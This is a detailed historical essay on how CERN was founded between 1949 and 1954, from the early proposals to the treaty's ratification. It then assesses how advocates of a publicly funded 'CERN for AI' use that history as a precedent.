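# The founding of CERN, 1949–1954, and its use as a precedent for a "CERN for AI"

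## Who proposed a European physics laboratory, and why?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a laboratory near Geneva where physicists study the smallest constituents of matter using machines that its member states fund jointly. People who want governments to pool money and talent in a public AI laboratory often call their proposal a "CERN for AI", and they cite CERN's founding, between 1949 and 1954, as proof that states can do this.

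### Accelerators, reactors and the question of cost

The machines are particle accelerators, which speed up charged particles, such as protons, with electric fields and steer them with magnets until they strike a target. Physicists study what comes out of the collisions. Higher energy lets them see finer structure and create heavier particles. In a cyclotron, the classic design of the 1930s, the particles spiral outward between the poles of one large magnet and get an electric push twice in each turn. At high energies they become effectively heavier and fall out of step with the pushes. The synchro-cyclotron compensates by lowering the frequency of the pushes as the particles gain speed. The synchrotron keeps the particles on a ring of fixed size by strengthening the magnetic field as they accelerate, so it needs magnets only along the ring. With either design, reaching higher energies requires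 larger or more numerous magnets, which raises the cost.

A nuclear reactor, then called a "pile", sustains a chain reaction of fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Physicists can use its neutrons for research, but its heat can also generate electricity, and it can produce plutonium for bombs.

High-energy physics is the study of particles using accelerators or cosmic rays, which arrive from space. It has no direct use in power or weapons, but around 1950 few people outside the laboratories made that distinction. The historian John Krige wrote in *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN* (2004) that the field had not yet separated from nuclear research, and that people associated physics with bombs, power reactors and state secrets.

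Denmark, France, Germany and Italy were among the leaders in nuclear physics in the 1930s. The war shut them out of later progress in the field, and afterwards the United States and Britain maintained secrecy around it, as Petitjean (2006) recounts in *Cool heads in the cold war*, a chapter in a UNESCO history. Many scientists had also left the continent. Edoardo Amaldi, the leading nuclear physicist still in Rome, had seen colleagues such as Gian Carlo Wick and Giuseppe Cocconi go to America, and hoped that a European laboratory would bring them back.

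The cost of the new machines was another reason for a joint laboratory. Lew Kowarski, a physicist who took part in the planning from the start, wrote CERN's own early history, *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961). He dated the need for new equipment to 1947, when a synchro-cyclotron in California began to produce discoveries. The need for a joint effort became clear more slowly, as no European state showed any willingness to pay the cost of staying at the forefront. Kowarski referred only to willingness, and France or Britain may have been able to find the money. Britain was building large machines of its own, considered itself ahead of its neighbours and, by Petitjean's account, stayed away from the first European meetings. Even in America, nine East Coast universities had joined forces to set up Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

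### Private talks, 1946 to 1949

The idea of a shared European laboratory seems to have taken shape in private talks alongside United Nations negotiations on atomic energy. In 1946 the UN set up a commission to work out how to bring atomic energy under international control, and the diplomats sent to it needed physicists to advise them. According to Kowarski, the physicists met daily, learned to work with diplomats, and soon noticed that they could use this skill for their own purposes. He named three scientists as the earliest leading contributors to the private talks: the Dutch theorist Hendrik Kramers, the French physicist Pierre Auger and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. François de Rose, who represented France on the commission with Kowarski as an adviser, was among the first diplomats to join in.

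De Rose later recalled Oppenheimer telling him that Americans had learned their physics in Europe, but that research would soon need money and industry beyond the means of any one European country. According to de Rose, Oppenheimer said Europeans should therefore pool their resources, since it would be unhealthy if they had to go to the United States or the Soviet Union to do fundamental work. De Rose used nearly the same words in a 2004 interview, which CERN has republished, and in a CERN Courier article, *Origins* (2014). Both times he presented them as the gist of what Oppenheimer had said.

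De Rose's two accounts differ on what happened next. In both, he and Francis Perrin, a French physicist and atomic energy official, toured European capitals to test the idea. In the 2004 version they went in 1949 and failed. Scientists feared that a big centre would take funds from their own laboratories. Governments associated "atomic research" with the bomb and worried about the American reaction. Their unease was made worse because Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a prominent Communist, ran the French atomic energy commission. In the 2014 version the tour took place early in 1950, when Perrin was already high commissioner. Amaldi in Italy, Niels Bohr in Copenhagen and Paul Scherrer in Switzerland responded well, though other capitals were less enthusiastic. De Rose was recalling these events more than half a century later, and neither version settles the date. In both versions the tour spread the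 idea, but neither mentions a government committing itself.

Amaldi came to the idea differently. He had gone to Berkeley in 1936 to learn about cyclotrons from their inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and had tried to get one built in Rome in 1942. In a CERN Courier interview, *Edoardo Amaldi and the birth of Big Science* (2025), his son Ugo, also a physicist, traced the beginnings of the European project to a 1946 conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Amaldi talked with the British physicist John Cockcroft. Ugo also remembered lunchtime talk of a new laboratory in 1948 and 1949, when his father was discussing it with two friends, Gilberto Bernardini and Bruno Ferretti. According to Khan's letter to the magazine Physics Today, *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), Amaldi's group in Rome was looking into the energies and costs of possible accelerators by 1949. This was more concrete than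 anything de Rose reported from the UN talks. Amaldi also wrote regularly to Bernardini, who was at Columbia University in New York, where his colleagues included Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of Brookhaven.

### De Broglie's message to Lausanne

The proposal first became public at the European Cultural Conference in Lausanne, which opened in December 1949. The European Movement, a campaign for the political union of Europe, organized the conference, and about 150 people attended. Raoul Dautry, the administrator of the French atomic energy commission, was one of the campaign's leaders. Kowarski credited Dautry with making the first link between the physicists and the campaigners, in consultation with de Rose and Kowarski himself. Denis de Rougemont, a Swiss writer, worked on the political side. He had argued since 1946 that science could help unite Europe, according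 to Shells and Pebbles' *CERN* (2025).

On 9 December Dautry read out a message from Louis de Broglie, the French theorist who had won a Nobel prize for showing that matter behaves like waves. De Broglie argued that as the sciences become more specialised, scientists need more contact and coordination to keep their efforts from scattering, and that organisation within one nation can no longer provide this. Since people were talking of uniting the peoples of Europe, he proposed a laboratory or institution where scientists could work in some sense outside and above the participating nations. Funding from many states would give it the resources for tasks too large and expensive for a national laboratory. It would also compare methods and carry out common programmes of research.

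De Broglie cited as a model the International Bureau of Weights and Measures at Sèvres, outside Paris, which maintains the standards behind the metric system. He said it had existed for nearly ninety years, but it was founded in 1875, seventy-four years earlier. He conceded that the bureau dealt only with measurement, but said it gave some idea of what international laboratories might do for other branches of science. Because the state of the world ruled out global centres for the time being, he suggested starting within a European federation.

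He wrote that it was not for him to lay down a plan or programme, because the needs of physics, medicine and radio engineering differed and countries did not share the same interests. He was more definite that cooperation would be easier in science than elsewhere, since material and national interests played a smaller part in it, and that success there would set an example for other fields.

De Broglie's message does not mention accelerators or nuclear physics, and Kowarski found the omission of nuclear physics curious. It also does not give the reason that Khan ascribes to de Broglie, which was to halt the flight of physicists to North America. Amaldi was the one who had that worry.

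Dautry raised the subject of nuclear physics in a speech of his own, telling the delegates that no single country could bring Europe up to American standards in atomic research, according to a newspaper report from Lausanne, *An Atom Institute Urged for Europe*. The conference recommended a European institute of nuclear physics. The European Cultural Centre, which grew out of the conference, describes the proposal a little differently in its *History*, as an institute of nuclear science focused on everyday applications. On that description, the Lausanne resolution seems to be at least as much about atomic energy as about the study of particles.

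As Kowarski described the physicists' problem, atomic energy made the public willing to spend money, but it also brought secrecy and divided nations. The solution was to choose a subject close enough to fission to benefit national programmes but far enough from it to avoid the taboos on uranium, and high-energy physics met both conditions. Kowarski claimed that the promoters clearly recognised this by June 1950, which probably oversimplifies what happened. Krige found that the French were still actively promoting a reactor at that point, and a group of physicists decided in favour of an accelerator only at a meeting in Geneva that December.

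### Rabi at Florence

In June 1950 Rabi went to Florence as a member of the American delegation to the general conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. On the way he stopped in Rome to discuss the laboratory with Amaldi. On 7 June he proposed a nuclear physics laboratory in Western Europe as the first of several centres for pure research. The New York Times' *An Atomic Center in Europe Is Urged* (1950) appeared the next day. Rabi had in mind a large instrument like those being built in America and Britain, and explained afterwards that he meant a cyclotron like those at Columbia, MIT and Cornell. He told the delegates that Belgian, Dutch, West German, French, Italian and Swiss scientists would support the laboratory. Some delegates guessed that it would cost more than $3 million, but the first seven-year budget, in 1952, came to $27.3 million.

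The resolution UNESCO adopted was much vaguer than the speech and mentioned neither physics nor Europe. It authorised the Director-General to "assist and encourage" regional research centres and laboratories in fields "where the effort of any one country in the region is insufficient", and to find out what was needed, what it might cost and where it might be located.

In Kowarski's reprint, its last clause says that the Director-General may help to draw up programmes, "contributing to the cost of construction or of maintenance" out of UNESCO's regular budget. The word "without" has almost certainly dropped out before "contributing", which reverses UNESCO's role. According to the New York Times, Rabi stressed that UNESCO should not pay for building or upkeep from its regular budget, and asked only for about $5,000 to choose a site and obtain estimates. Kowarski wrote that Auger, by then UNESCO's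 director of natural sciences, left Florence with authority to act but without adequate money. UNESCO was to start the project, and the states that wanted a laboratory would have to pay for it.

### What Rabi wanted

The resolution was modest, but it mattered because Rabi had proposed it. Europeans had feared that the United States would object to any nuclear laboratory on the continent, and Rabi spoke with the State Department's authorisation. In his article, Krige tries to explain why the department gave it.

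Part of his answer is the Soviet atomic bomb test of August 1949, which ended the American monopoly and weakened much of the case for secrecy toward allies. Another part is scientific self-interest. President Truman had recently backed the hydrogen bomb, and Edward Teller, its chief advocate, wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. If Europeans kept up open research on particles in the meantime, Americans would benefit from the results. Americans could also learn what their colleagues elsewhere were capable of by discussing physics with them informally. Krige admits that this may sound "excessively conspiratorial", but a State Department report of May 1950, from a panel that included Rabi, recommended scientific exchange partly for this reason.

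The argument centres on Germany. When Rabi spoke in June 1950, West Germany had only just regained some sovereignty and did not yet belong to UNESCO. An Allied law of 1946 forbade German scientists to do applied nuclear physics or build reactors, and as late as August 1948 the American military government refused to let physicists in Göttingen have even a small accelerator built. Two years later, Rabi offered West Germany a place in a major accelerator laboratory. Krige connects the change with the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for rebuilding Western Europe. Its planners wanted German industry and science to recover inside common institutions that would restrain them. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed the same approach for coal and steel on 9 May 1950, a month before Rabi spoke.

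On this reading, the laboratory could not have a reactor because the Germans could not have joined a laboratory that had one. Rabi often named Brookhaven as his model. Brookhaven was getting both a reactor and a large accelerator, and many Europeans thought he was offering them both. Krige argues that Rabi meant Brookhaven only as a model for how to organise the laboratory, with governments taking the place of universities.

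Rabi certainly wanted West Germany included, since the newspaper report has it in his list. His motive for leaving out the reactor is less clear. Krige infers that Germany was the main consideration, and in a longer paper, *Isidor I. Rabi and CERN* (2005), he puts this forward as a suggestion. In later interviews Rabi gave a broader reason. He said that reactors meant atomic power, and that national interest and each country's wish for a privileged relationship with Washington would break up a joint project. The two reasons are compatible, and Kowarski's account shows that Europeans had their own reasons for avoiding fission. The laboratory shared the Marshall Plan's aims but received no money from it. The British physicist George Thomson proposed in Florence that Marshall funds should cover construction, and Rabi later asked for some at the relevant office in Paris, without success.

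### Who was the "father of CERN"?

Herwig Schopper, a former director-general of CERN, thought that Krige's article gave Rabi too much credit. In a letter to Physics Today, also headed *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005), he called Rabi's Florence speech an important milestone but wrote that it "essentially summarized" two earlier initiatives, one by physicists such as Amaldi, Auger, Kowarski and Perrin, and the other by de Rougemont and the politicians around him. Schopper argued that Rabi could hardly have acted without their preparatory work and that afterwards, in Rabi's own words, he "bowed out". Schopper also offered a different motive for Rabi, writing that he regarded CERN as a peaceful compensation for the bomb and had spoken in similar terms at the laboratory's thirtieth anniversary in 1984.

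Krige replied under the same heading (2005) that he had not meant to assign credit. He had wanted to show that Rabi spoke with a foreign policy agenda, and he referred readers interested in the other contributors to the long history of CERN that he had written with three colleagues. His reply is fair as far as it goes. Schopper had shown that the idea was not Rabi's, but Krige's argument does not depend on who had the idea. Rabi added American consent, which he gave in public. De Rose, who had good reason to stress the earlier talks, wrote that Rabi more or less repeated what Oppenheimer had said in private, but in the same passage he called the speech a turning point. Petitjean also found that the project had no governmental support before Florence.

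Contemporaries also seem to have regarded the laboratory as an American proposal. In *Zucker’s Article Protested*, a letter written less than a year after Florence, Amaldi (1951) described it as "put forward by the American delegation" and did not mention his own part. He was rebutting a claim that Italian physicists disliked the plan, so he had little reason to recount its origins, but he might have described it differently if he had thought of the project as his own.

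According to Krige, Bohr and Werner Heisenberg called Rabi the father of the laboratory, and they were thinking of the reassurance from Washington. De Rougemont told Schopper that he was one of the founding fathers and produced documents to prove it. His claim rests on the campaign for European unity. CERN's own timeline credits de Broglie with the first official proposal, but it was official only in the sense that his message was read aloud at a conference of campaigners. CERN has also honoured de Rose, in a notice of his memoirs, as its last surviving founding father, although by one of his own accounts the work it honoured him for had failed. Petitjean and Khan put Amaldi at the centre, and he has perhaps the best claim of those who were active both before and after Florence. The Independent's *Obituary* of Auger lists Auger, Amaldi and de Rougemont, and praises Auger for making Rabi's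 resolution a reality. That work had hardly begun in June 1950, when the laboratory had no site, budget or member states.

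## How did the proposal become a treaty organisation?

The first pledge of money came six months after Florence, at the December 1950 meeting in Geneva that settled on an accelerator. The European Cultural Centre called the meeting, and de Rougemont chaired it. Gustavo Colonnetti made the pledge for the Italian government, and the French and Belgian governments soon did the same. Kowarski put the total at about $10,000. Early in 1951 Auger set up an office at UNESCO, with Jean Mussard as its secretary and a resident technical expert, and began looking for physicists who could work out what the laboratory should be.

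### Auger's consultants

Governments usually set up organisations of this kind by naming official experts, who negotiated on their behalf from the first meeting. Auger instead picked the physicists himself, and they served as individuals and reported to him. Kowarski called the procedure "deliberately unorthodox" without spelling out Auger's reasons, but they can be inferred. Florence had produced only a general idea, as Petitjean notes, and some people took "intergovernmental" to mean cumbersome. Physicists speaking for themselves could describe the laboratory before official delegates had to defend national positions on it. They could also come from countries whose governments were undecided, as Britain's was.

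The people Auger chose might design something their governments would refuse. To reduce that risk, he consulted widely before choosing them, with a good deal of help from Amaldi, and looked for people who could explain the views held in their own countries.

Consultants from eight countries, including Britain, met at UNESCO in May 1951 and proposed two machines. One was an accelerator "second to none in the world". The other was smaller and more conventional, so that Europeans could start experiments together while the larger one was being built. To avoid asking governments for the whole laboratory at once, the consultants proposed a provisional organisation that would first spend 12 to 18 months, and $200,000 to $250,000, on plans and a budget for the following six or seven years. That was enough money to hire some of Europe's best experts, part-time if necessary. As an inducement, every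 member state could use the plans, estimates and drawings freely, so even a government that went no further would get something for its money.

### The case for Copenhagen

Kowarski remembered the British at this stage as undecided but "interested and benevolent". Petitjean writes that the British opposed the plan and wanted a much more modest laboratory, an annex to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. The British physicist Skinner spoke of "high-flown and crazy ideas which emanate from UNESCO".

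There was a serious argument behind the rudeness. Auger's project was still scientifically vague, and no group of states had ever created a major research laboratory. A new laboratory would need a site, workshops, financial rules and staff all at once, while an established centre already had most of these. Bohr's institute could also start training physicists years before a large accelerator was ready. Kowarski, however, thought the laboratory had to be autonomous, if only to show that it belonged to all its members. Rasmussen uses "People or machines?" as the title of the chapter on this dispute in *Det danske engagement i CERN 1950-70*, a thesis on Denmark's involvement in CERN.

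UNESCO's general conference preferred Auger's plan in July 1951, but the Anglo-Danish alternative was still under consideration when government delegates gathered in Paris that December at a meeting chaired by de Rose. Under their compromise, a council of state representatives would plan Auger's laboratory, and Copenhagen would host scientific work in the meantime.

No Soviet-bloc country took part. According to Kowarski, UNESCO had invited all its European members and the Eastern ones did not reply. Petitjean says the organisers had explicitly excluded them since the Geneva meeting a year earlier. Both accounts could be true if the invitation was a formality. Yugoslavia, which was communist but had broken with Moscow, did join.

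### The 1952 Agreement

Nine states signed the 1952 Agreement in Geneva on 15 February: West Germany, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. Belgium signed in April and Norway on 5 May. The signatories sent Rabi a message, which CERN has published, announcing the "official birth of the project you fathered at Florence".

The Agreement created the provisional council and required it to plan the laboratory, study the legal and financial problems, and send governments a report containing a draft convention. It was to last eighteen months unless the members extended it.

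Each state chose what to give. France made the largest pledge, 25 million francs, or about $71,000 at the official rate of 350 to the dollar. West Germany pledged $35,000, Italy $25,000, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia $10,000 each, and Norway at most $5,000. Sweden, Switzerland and Belgium set their contributions in their own currencies. Denmark offered the council the use of Bohr's institute instead of cash. The annex listing the contributions has no entry for Greece. With a later British gift, the council started with roughly 1 million Swiss francs, or about $230,000, the amount the consultants had asked for.

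The Agreement needed five states and $100,000 to take effect. West Germany, the Netherlands and Yugoslavia signed without requiring ratification, so it had three states and $55,000 on the first day. France's ratification on 11 April raised the total above $100,000, and Sweden's on 2 May supplied the fifth state. The council met three days later. Kowarski thought the process had gone so quickly because the sums were so small. The Agreement also let states take a full part in the council's work while they were still ratifying, and Belgium did not finish ratifying until August 1953.

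Britain stayed outside the council as an observer. According to Hansard (1952), the record of parliamentary debates, a minister told the House of Commons in October 1952 that the government had "not so far deemed it necessary" to join formally. He said it sympathised with the council's aims and had not decided whether to take part in an eventual laboratory. Two days later another member asked Winston Churchill, the prime minister, how this fitted with his speeches on European unity. Hansard records his reply as "Well, there are a lot of strange things in the world." British scientists attended anyway, and Kowarski found little practical difference between an observer and a member.

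### Planning the machines

At its first session, in May 1952, the provisional council made Amaldi secretary-general and appointed the heads of four study groups. Cornelis Bakker in Amsterdam led the synchro-cyclotron group, and the Norwegian engineer Odd Dahl led the group for the larger machine. Kowarski was responsible for the site, buildings, workshops and administrative rules, and Bohr for theory. The seven senior officials, including two deputies, lived in seven countries, and most spent only a third or half of their time on the project. Kowarski admitted that this arrangement was disruptive.

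Bakker had to produce workable plans for a known kind of machine and have them ready for contractors as soon as the permanent organisation could sign contracts. CERN's *Early beginnings* gives the machine's required energy as at least 500 MeV. An electronvolt is the energy that a proton gains when it crosses one volt. An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a GeV is a billion.

Dahl's group had only been told to explore "the biggest machine in the world". In June 1952 a committee under Heisenberg recommended a proton synchrotron of at least 10 GeV. That year physicists at Brookhaven invented strong focusing, an arrangement in which successive magnets alternately squeeze and spread the beam. This keeps the protons in a much narrower channel, so the magnets can be smaller and the same money buys a higher energy. By October Dahl's group had decided to study the idea in detail, and it went on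 to plan a machine of 20 to 30 GeV. Nobody had built one like it, so the group had to do many basic experiments first. CERN completed the synchrotron in November 1959, before Brookhaven finished its similar machine.

### Choosing Geneva

Four governments offered sites: Copenhagen, Longjumeau near Paris, Arnhem in the Netherlands, and Geneva. Kowarski's group sent the local authorities a uniform questionnaire and compared the answers. Geneva won because of its central position, Swiss neutrality and the international organisations already there, according to CERN's *Where to build?*

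Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics, describes a messier process in a 2024 article based on the official history of CERN. All four sites met the technical requirements, so the council had to bargain over the choice when it met in Amsterdam in October 1952. Denmark seemed remote and too much under Bohr's influence, and the British, who had supported it, began to worry that it was close to Russia. The Danes withdrew on condition that Copenhagen became the centre for theory. France withdrew because many delegates wanted a smaller and less dominant host. France and Italy then backed Geneva, while the northern countries, Britain and West Germany preferred Arnhem. Jan Hendrik Bannier, the Dutch delegate, recalled thirty years later that if the fight had gone on "the French delegation would have walked away". He gave up Arnhem, and the minutes record a unanimous decision for Geneva.

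The council expected to keep its theoretical work in Copenhagen for three years. Rasmussen dates the theory group there from 1952 to 1957 and considers it a good result for Danes who had failed to get the laboratory itself.

The people of Geneva still had to agree. The local section of the communist Workers' Party collected 7,634 signatures for an initiative against the laboratory. *The boson finds a home*, a chapter in an online history of international Geneva, reports that Swiss communists objected to the absence of the Soviet Union, while others feared for Swiss neutrality. William Rappard, who had helped bring the League of Nations to the city, asked whether Hitler would have respected Swiss territory if Switzerland had shared such an institute with the Third Reich. *1954 : le CERN s'installe à Meyrin* (Archives de la commune de Meyrin, 2023), a short history from the village that was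 to host the site, also describes fears of dangerous emissions and wartime bombing. Some of Meyrin's councillors worried about traffic and the loss of farmland, but the council approved the plan by thirteen votes to one.

Supporters replied that the research would serve neither weapons nor energy production, and that Zurich already had small accelerators in the middle of the city. On 28 June 1953 voters rejected the initiative by 16,539 votes to 7,332, fewer than the number of people who had signed it. About 69% voted against it, a little below the "over 70%" that Kowarski remembered.

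### What the states agreed to

The first seven-year budget, presented in Amsterdam, came to 120 million Swiss francs. In March 1953 the study groups raised the estimate to 130 million. The council took note of the new figure without formally approving it.

Britain became much more involved after Amaldi visited London in December 1952. The head of the government's research department, Ben Lockspeiser, became a leading voice on the two hardest subjects, the Convention's text and the division of costs. On 1 July 1953 he signed the Convention in Paris for Britain, alongside delegates of eight other states. Switzerland signed on 17 July, Denmark on 23 December, and Norway on 31 December, the last day allowed.

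Article II limits the organisation to nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and research essentially related to it. The organisation must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available, but a member state may withhold its own information if it thinks disclosure would harm its security. The article also names the two machines, a proton synchrotron of more than 10 GeV and a synchro-cyclotron of about 600 MeV, so states knew what they were paying for. The words "more than" left room for the higher energies that strong focusing could allow. States could decline to join or finance any supplementary programme.

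Each state has one vote on the council, whatever it pays. A simple majority decides ordinary questions, including the budget. A few matters, such as the appointment of the director or the scale of contributions, require the votes of two-thirds of all members. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy were to provide 75.58% of the money, but the other eight states made up exactly two-thirds of the membership and could in principle outvote them under either rule.

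In practice the council looked for agreement. In October 1953 nearly all its members wanted Bakker as the first director-general, but Heisenberg objected on behalf of West Germany and the council dropped the item. Kowarski explains in *CERN's First Director-General, 1954-1955* that the members considered unanimity essential for this appointment, although the Convention did not require it. The post went to Felix Bloch, a Swiss-American Nobel laureate whom Bohr and Heisenberg favoured.

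West Germany had an equal vote, but none of the first division leaders was German, as Krige points out in *The "Problem of Evil" and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*. CERN officials told Heisenberg that the German candidates had not been among the best. He did not believe them, and Krige also sees lasting hostility over the war behind the appointments.

Contributions are based on national income. A schedule annexed to the Convention fixed the shares until the end of 1956. After that, the council was to recalculate them every three years, using each country's average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. No state has to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. This cap, along with the right to stay out of supplementary programmes, gave the larger countries some protection against being outvoted.

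No state could give notice of withdrawal until the Convention had been in force for seven years, the period the construction budget covered. Notice given in the first nine months of a year takes effect at the end of that year, and later notice takes effect at the end of the following year. Verdragenbank's *Convention for the establishment of a European Organisation for Nuclear Research*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, dates Yugoslavia's notice to 29 September 1961, seven years to the day after the Convention took force. Because it gave notice before October, Yugoslavia left on 31 December 1961 rather than a year later.

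### Building without a treaty

The organisation could not come into existence until enough of the signatory states had ratified. Until then, the provisional council had only the powers of the 1952 Agreement, which its members extended on 30 June 1953. Its legal role was still to supervise scattered planning groups, but it began to set up the laboratory. It hired an architect, moved the synchrotron group to Geneva in October 1953, and called for further contributions as the original money ran out. Young scientists and engineers gave up secure positions at home, relying on what Kowarski called a "moral commitment".

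Excavation began at Meyrin on 17 May 1954. CERN describes a quiet, unofficial ceremony watched by staff and representatives of the Geneva authorities. Only Britain, Switzerland and Denmark, which accounted for 30% of the contributions, had ratified by then. Kowarski wrote that all this work would have been a waste of money and effort if ratification had failed, but that the people in charge would hardly have accepted that they were gambling.

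The Convention could enter into force only after at least seven states had ratified it. These had to include Switzerland, as the host, and account for at least 75% of the contributions. The table uses the scale and dates that Kowarski reprinted.

| State | Ratified | Share (%) | Running total (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| United Kingdom | 30 December 1953 | 23.84 | 23.84 |
| Switzerland | 12 February 1954 | 3.71 | 27.55 |
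| Denmark | 5 April 1954 | 2.48 | 30.03 |
| Netherlands | 15 June 1954 | 3.68 | 33.71 |
| Greece | 7 July 1954 | 0.97 | 34.68 |
| Sweden | 15 July 1954 | 4.98 | 39.66 |
| Belgium | 19 July 1954 | 4.88 | 44.54 |
| France | 29 September 1954 | 23.84 | 68.38 |
| West Germany | 29 September 1954 | 17.70 | 86.08 |
| Norway | 4 October 1954 | 1.79 | 87.87 |
| Yugoslavia | 9 February 1955 | 1.93 | 89.80 |
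| Italy | 24 February 1955 | 10.20 | 100.00 |

By 19 July 1954 seven states had ratified, including Switzerland, but they would pay only 44.54% of the costs. Ratification by France alone would have raised this to 68.38%, and by West Germany alone to 62.24%, neither of which was enough. Both countries deposited their ratifications on 29 September, which raised the total to 86.08%.

Switzerland was the only state with an outright veto. Without France, the other eleven states accounted for 76.16% of contributions, enough to bring the convention into force, but every one of them except Greece would have had to ratify. If West Germany had not ratified and the rest had kept to their actual dates, CERN would have had to wait for Italy's ratification in February 1955, just over nine months after the digging began.

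Mussard telegraphed the news to Amaldi. The provisional council had ceased to exist and the permanent one had not yet met. For eight days, according to Kowarski, Amaldi alone was responsible for the organisation's staff of 120 and everything it owned, including more than 4 million Swiss francs. The new council first met in Geneva on 7 and 8 October 1954, according to CERN, and confirmed Bloch as director-general.

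### Kowarski's explanation

Kowarski gave three reasons, which he called psychological, why CERN could do several years of practical work before it legally existed. He believed no earlier international scientific organisation had managed this.

He began with the ambition and clarity of the goal. He thought a huge machine stimulates active minds more than "the future of physical research" or international togetherness does, and he credited Auger with insisting on the largest and newest machine possible when others urged caution. The history partly supports him. The ambition attracted physicists but put off the British, and the smaller machine gave cautious governments a more certain project to fund.

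Kowarski's next reason was that scientists and engineers took part in planning the organisation at every stage. He argued that administrators know how to set up a suitable body, but only scientists know what it should do. He was one of those scientists, so he was not a neutral judge. But Auger's consultants did settle the main lines of the project before governments began to negotiate, and several of them later ran the study groups.

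Finally, the founders recognised that even a very big project starts slowly, and that modest funding and a simple legal arrangement can be enough while governments complete the full treaty. From May 1952 to September 1954 the provisional organisation spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs, less than 3% of the 130 million then planned for the laboratory. Kowarski called the assumption that the rest would follow "an act of faith". He thought the founders could make that assumption because they had a concrete ambition and had brought scientists and administrators together.

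## What story do AI advocates tell, and is it accurate?

### CERN's own version

People who cite CERN as a precedent for AI usually tell its founding in a few sentences, much as CERN does. In CERN's own timeline, European science is no longer world-class after the war, and "a handful of visionary scientists" imagine a laboratory that would unite Europe's physicists and let them share the rising cost of equipment. The timeline names Dautry, Auger, Kowarski, Amaldi and Bohr as pioneers. In this account, de Broglie makes the first official proposal, Rabi proposes the resolution in Florence, and eleven countries sign the 1952 Agreement. Britain signed the Convention a year later, which gives the usual count of twelve founding states.

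Nearly all of this is correct, except that Dautry was an administrator rather than a working scientist, and two of the eleven countries signed in April and May rather than February. The omissions matter more than these errors. The story leaves out the State Department's approval, the wish to tie in West Germany, the decision not to build a reactor, and the rival plan to build on Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, which makes the founding look like a good idea that governments simply agreed to fund.

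### The first calls for a CERN for AI

AI researchers were asking for a CERN for AI by 2017. In *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland traces the campaign to the future founders of CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. They argued that Europe's best AI researchers were scattered and needed a central place where they could agree on a few priorities. They also wanted more hardware, so that Europe could catch up with the United States and China. They proposed a publicly funded hub with a network of research clusters around it and close links to industry.

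The confederation started in 2018 under the name CLAIRE, and its *CERN for AI* page describes the idea as one of its signature elements since that year. Rüland found that CLAIRE's members persuaded several members of the European Parliament to back the proposal during debates on the EU's AI Act. CLAIRE's members also wrote opinion pieces for newspapers in several countries and organised events on the subject.

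### Recovery and sovereignty

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE, have told the founding story most fully. In a viewpoint that seems to date from October 2023, they presented CERN's approach as the answer to Europe's lack of scale and focus in AI. They had published a longer version in Science Business by 6 February 2026, when the university association CESAER announced it in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

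In this later version, Hoos and Irgens begin with a ravaged Europe whose brightest minds were leaving for America. They say twelve countries saw that Europe needed "a grasp on nuclear physics and atomic technology" to recover economically and secure its sovereignty. None could rival the superpowers alone, so they pooled their resources under a treaty. Hoos and Irgens think Europe faces a remarkably similar challenge today, because European scientists do much of the leading work in AI, but for American companies.

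The claim that Europe lost talent is well supported, since Amaldi hoped that a European laboratory would bring back colleagues who had gone to America. Hoos and Irgens write that scientists naturally went where the investments were, but money explains the departures after 1945 better than the earlier ones. The three scientists they name as giants of the field are weak examples of their claim: Einstein left Germany because of the Nazis, Bohr returned to Copenhagen after the war, and Schrödinger was working in Dublin.

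The claim that countries pooled their resources is also well supported, although Kowarski wrote only that no European state was willing to pay for a machine at the forefront, not that none could afford one.

The passage about atomic technology describes a laboratory that the founders decided not to build. In 1949 and 1950 the campaigners at Lausanne and some of the French wanted an institute that would work on atomic energy. The Convention instead limited CERN to pure and fundamental research, and the laboratory had no reactor. States pursued atomic technology mainly in national programmes, and some later also worked together in Euratom, which the six members of the European Economic Community set up in 1958. Euratom would therefore be the closer precedent for this part of the argument.

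Sovereignty is harder to judge, because the founders did want their research to depend less on America. But two of the people who urged them to build a laboratory, Oppenheimer and Rabi, were Americans, and according to Krige, the US government approved Rabi's speech for its own reasons. The founders gained scientific independence with American encouragement, which is quite different from the technological independence from American companies that Hoos and Irgens want.

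They also understate how ambitious their own example was when they say CERN grew from "a modest research facility". In 1951, Auger's consultants asked for an accelerator second to none in the world, and CERN finished its proton synchrotron before Brookhaven finished a similar machine. The council turned down the modest option, the Copenhagen annex.

### Six attributes of success

Hoos and Irgens list six attributes that CAIRNE considers key to CERN's success. They present the list as a blueprint, but it combines provisions of the Convention with habits the members developed around it.

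Some advocates of a "CERN for AI" correctly describe CERN as an intergovernmental organisation founded by treaty. They add that the treaty makes its funding substantial, stable and long-term. The Convention does bind each member to a share of the costs, but the council votes on the budget, and members could give notice to leave after seven years, as Yugoslavia did. The treaty made it awkward to stop paying, but decades of steady funding also depended on governments choosing to stay.

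The claim that CERN takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests, is stricter than the CERN Convention, which lets the director-general accept gifts and legacies, subject to the council's instructions, if any conditions attached are consistent with CERN's purposes. But governments did pay for the laboratory, so the claim fairly describes how it was built. Hoos and Irgens also call CERN independent of direct control by any one nation. The member states' equal votes support that description, although in 1953 the council dropped its preferred candidate for director-general because West Germany objected.

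According to Hoos and Irgens, each country appoints one scientific and one political delegate to the council, which balances scientific ambition against political reality. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the same arrangement. The Convention, however, allows each state up to two delegates and does not require either to be a scientist. Copying the treaty word for word would not guarantee the balance that CAIRNE admires, because it depends on whom governments choose to send.

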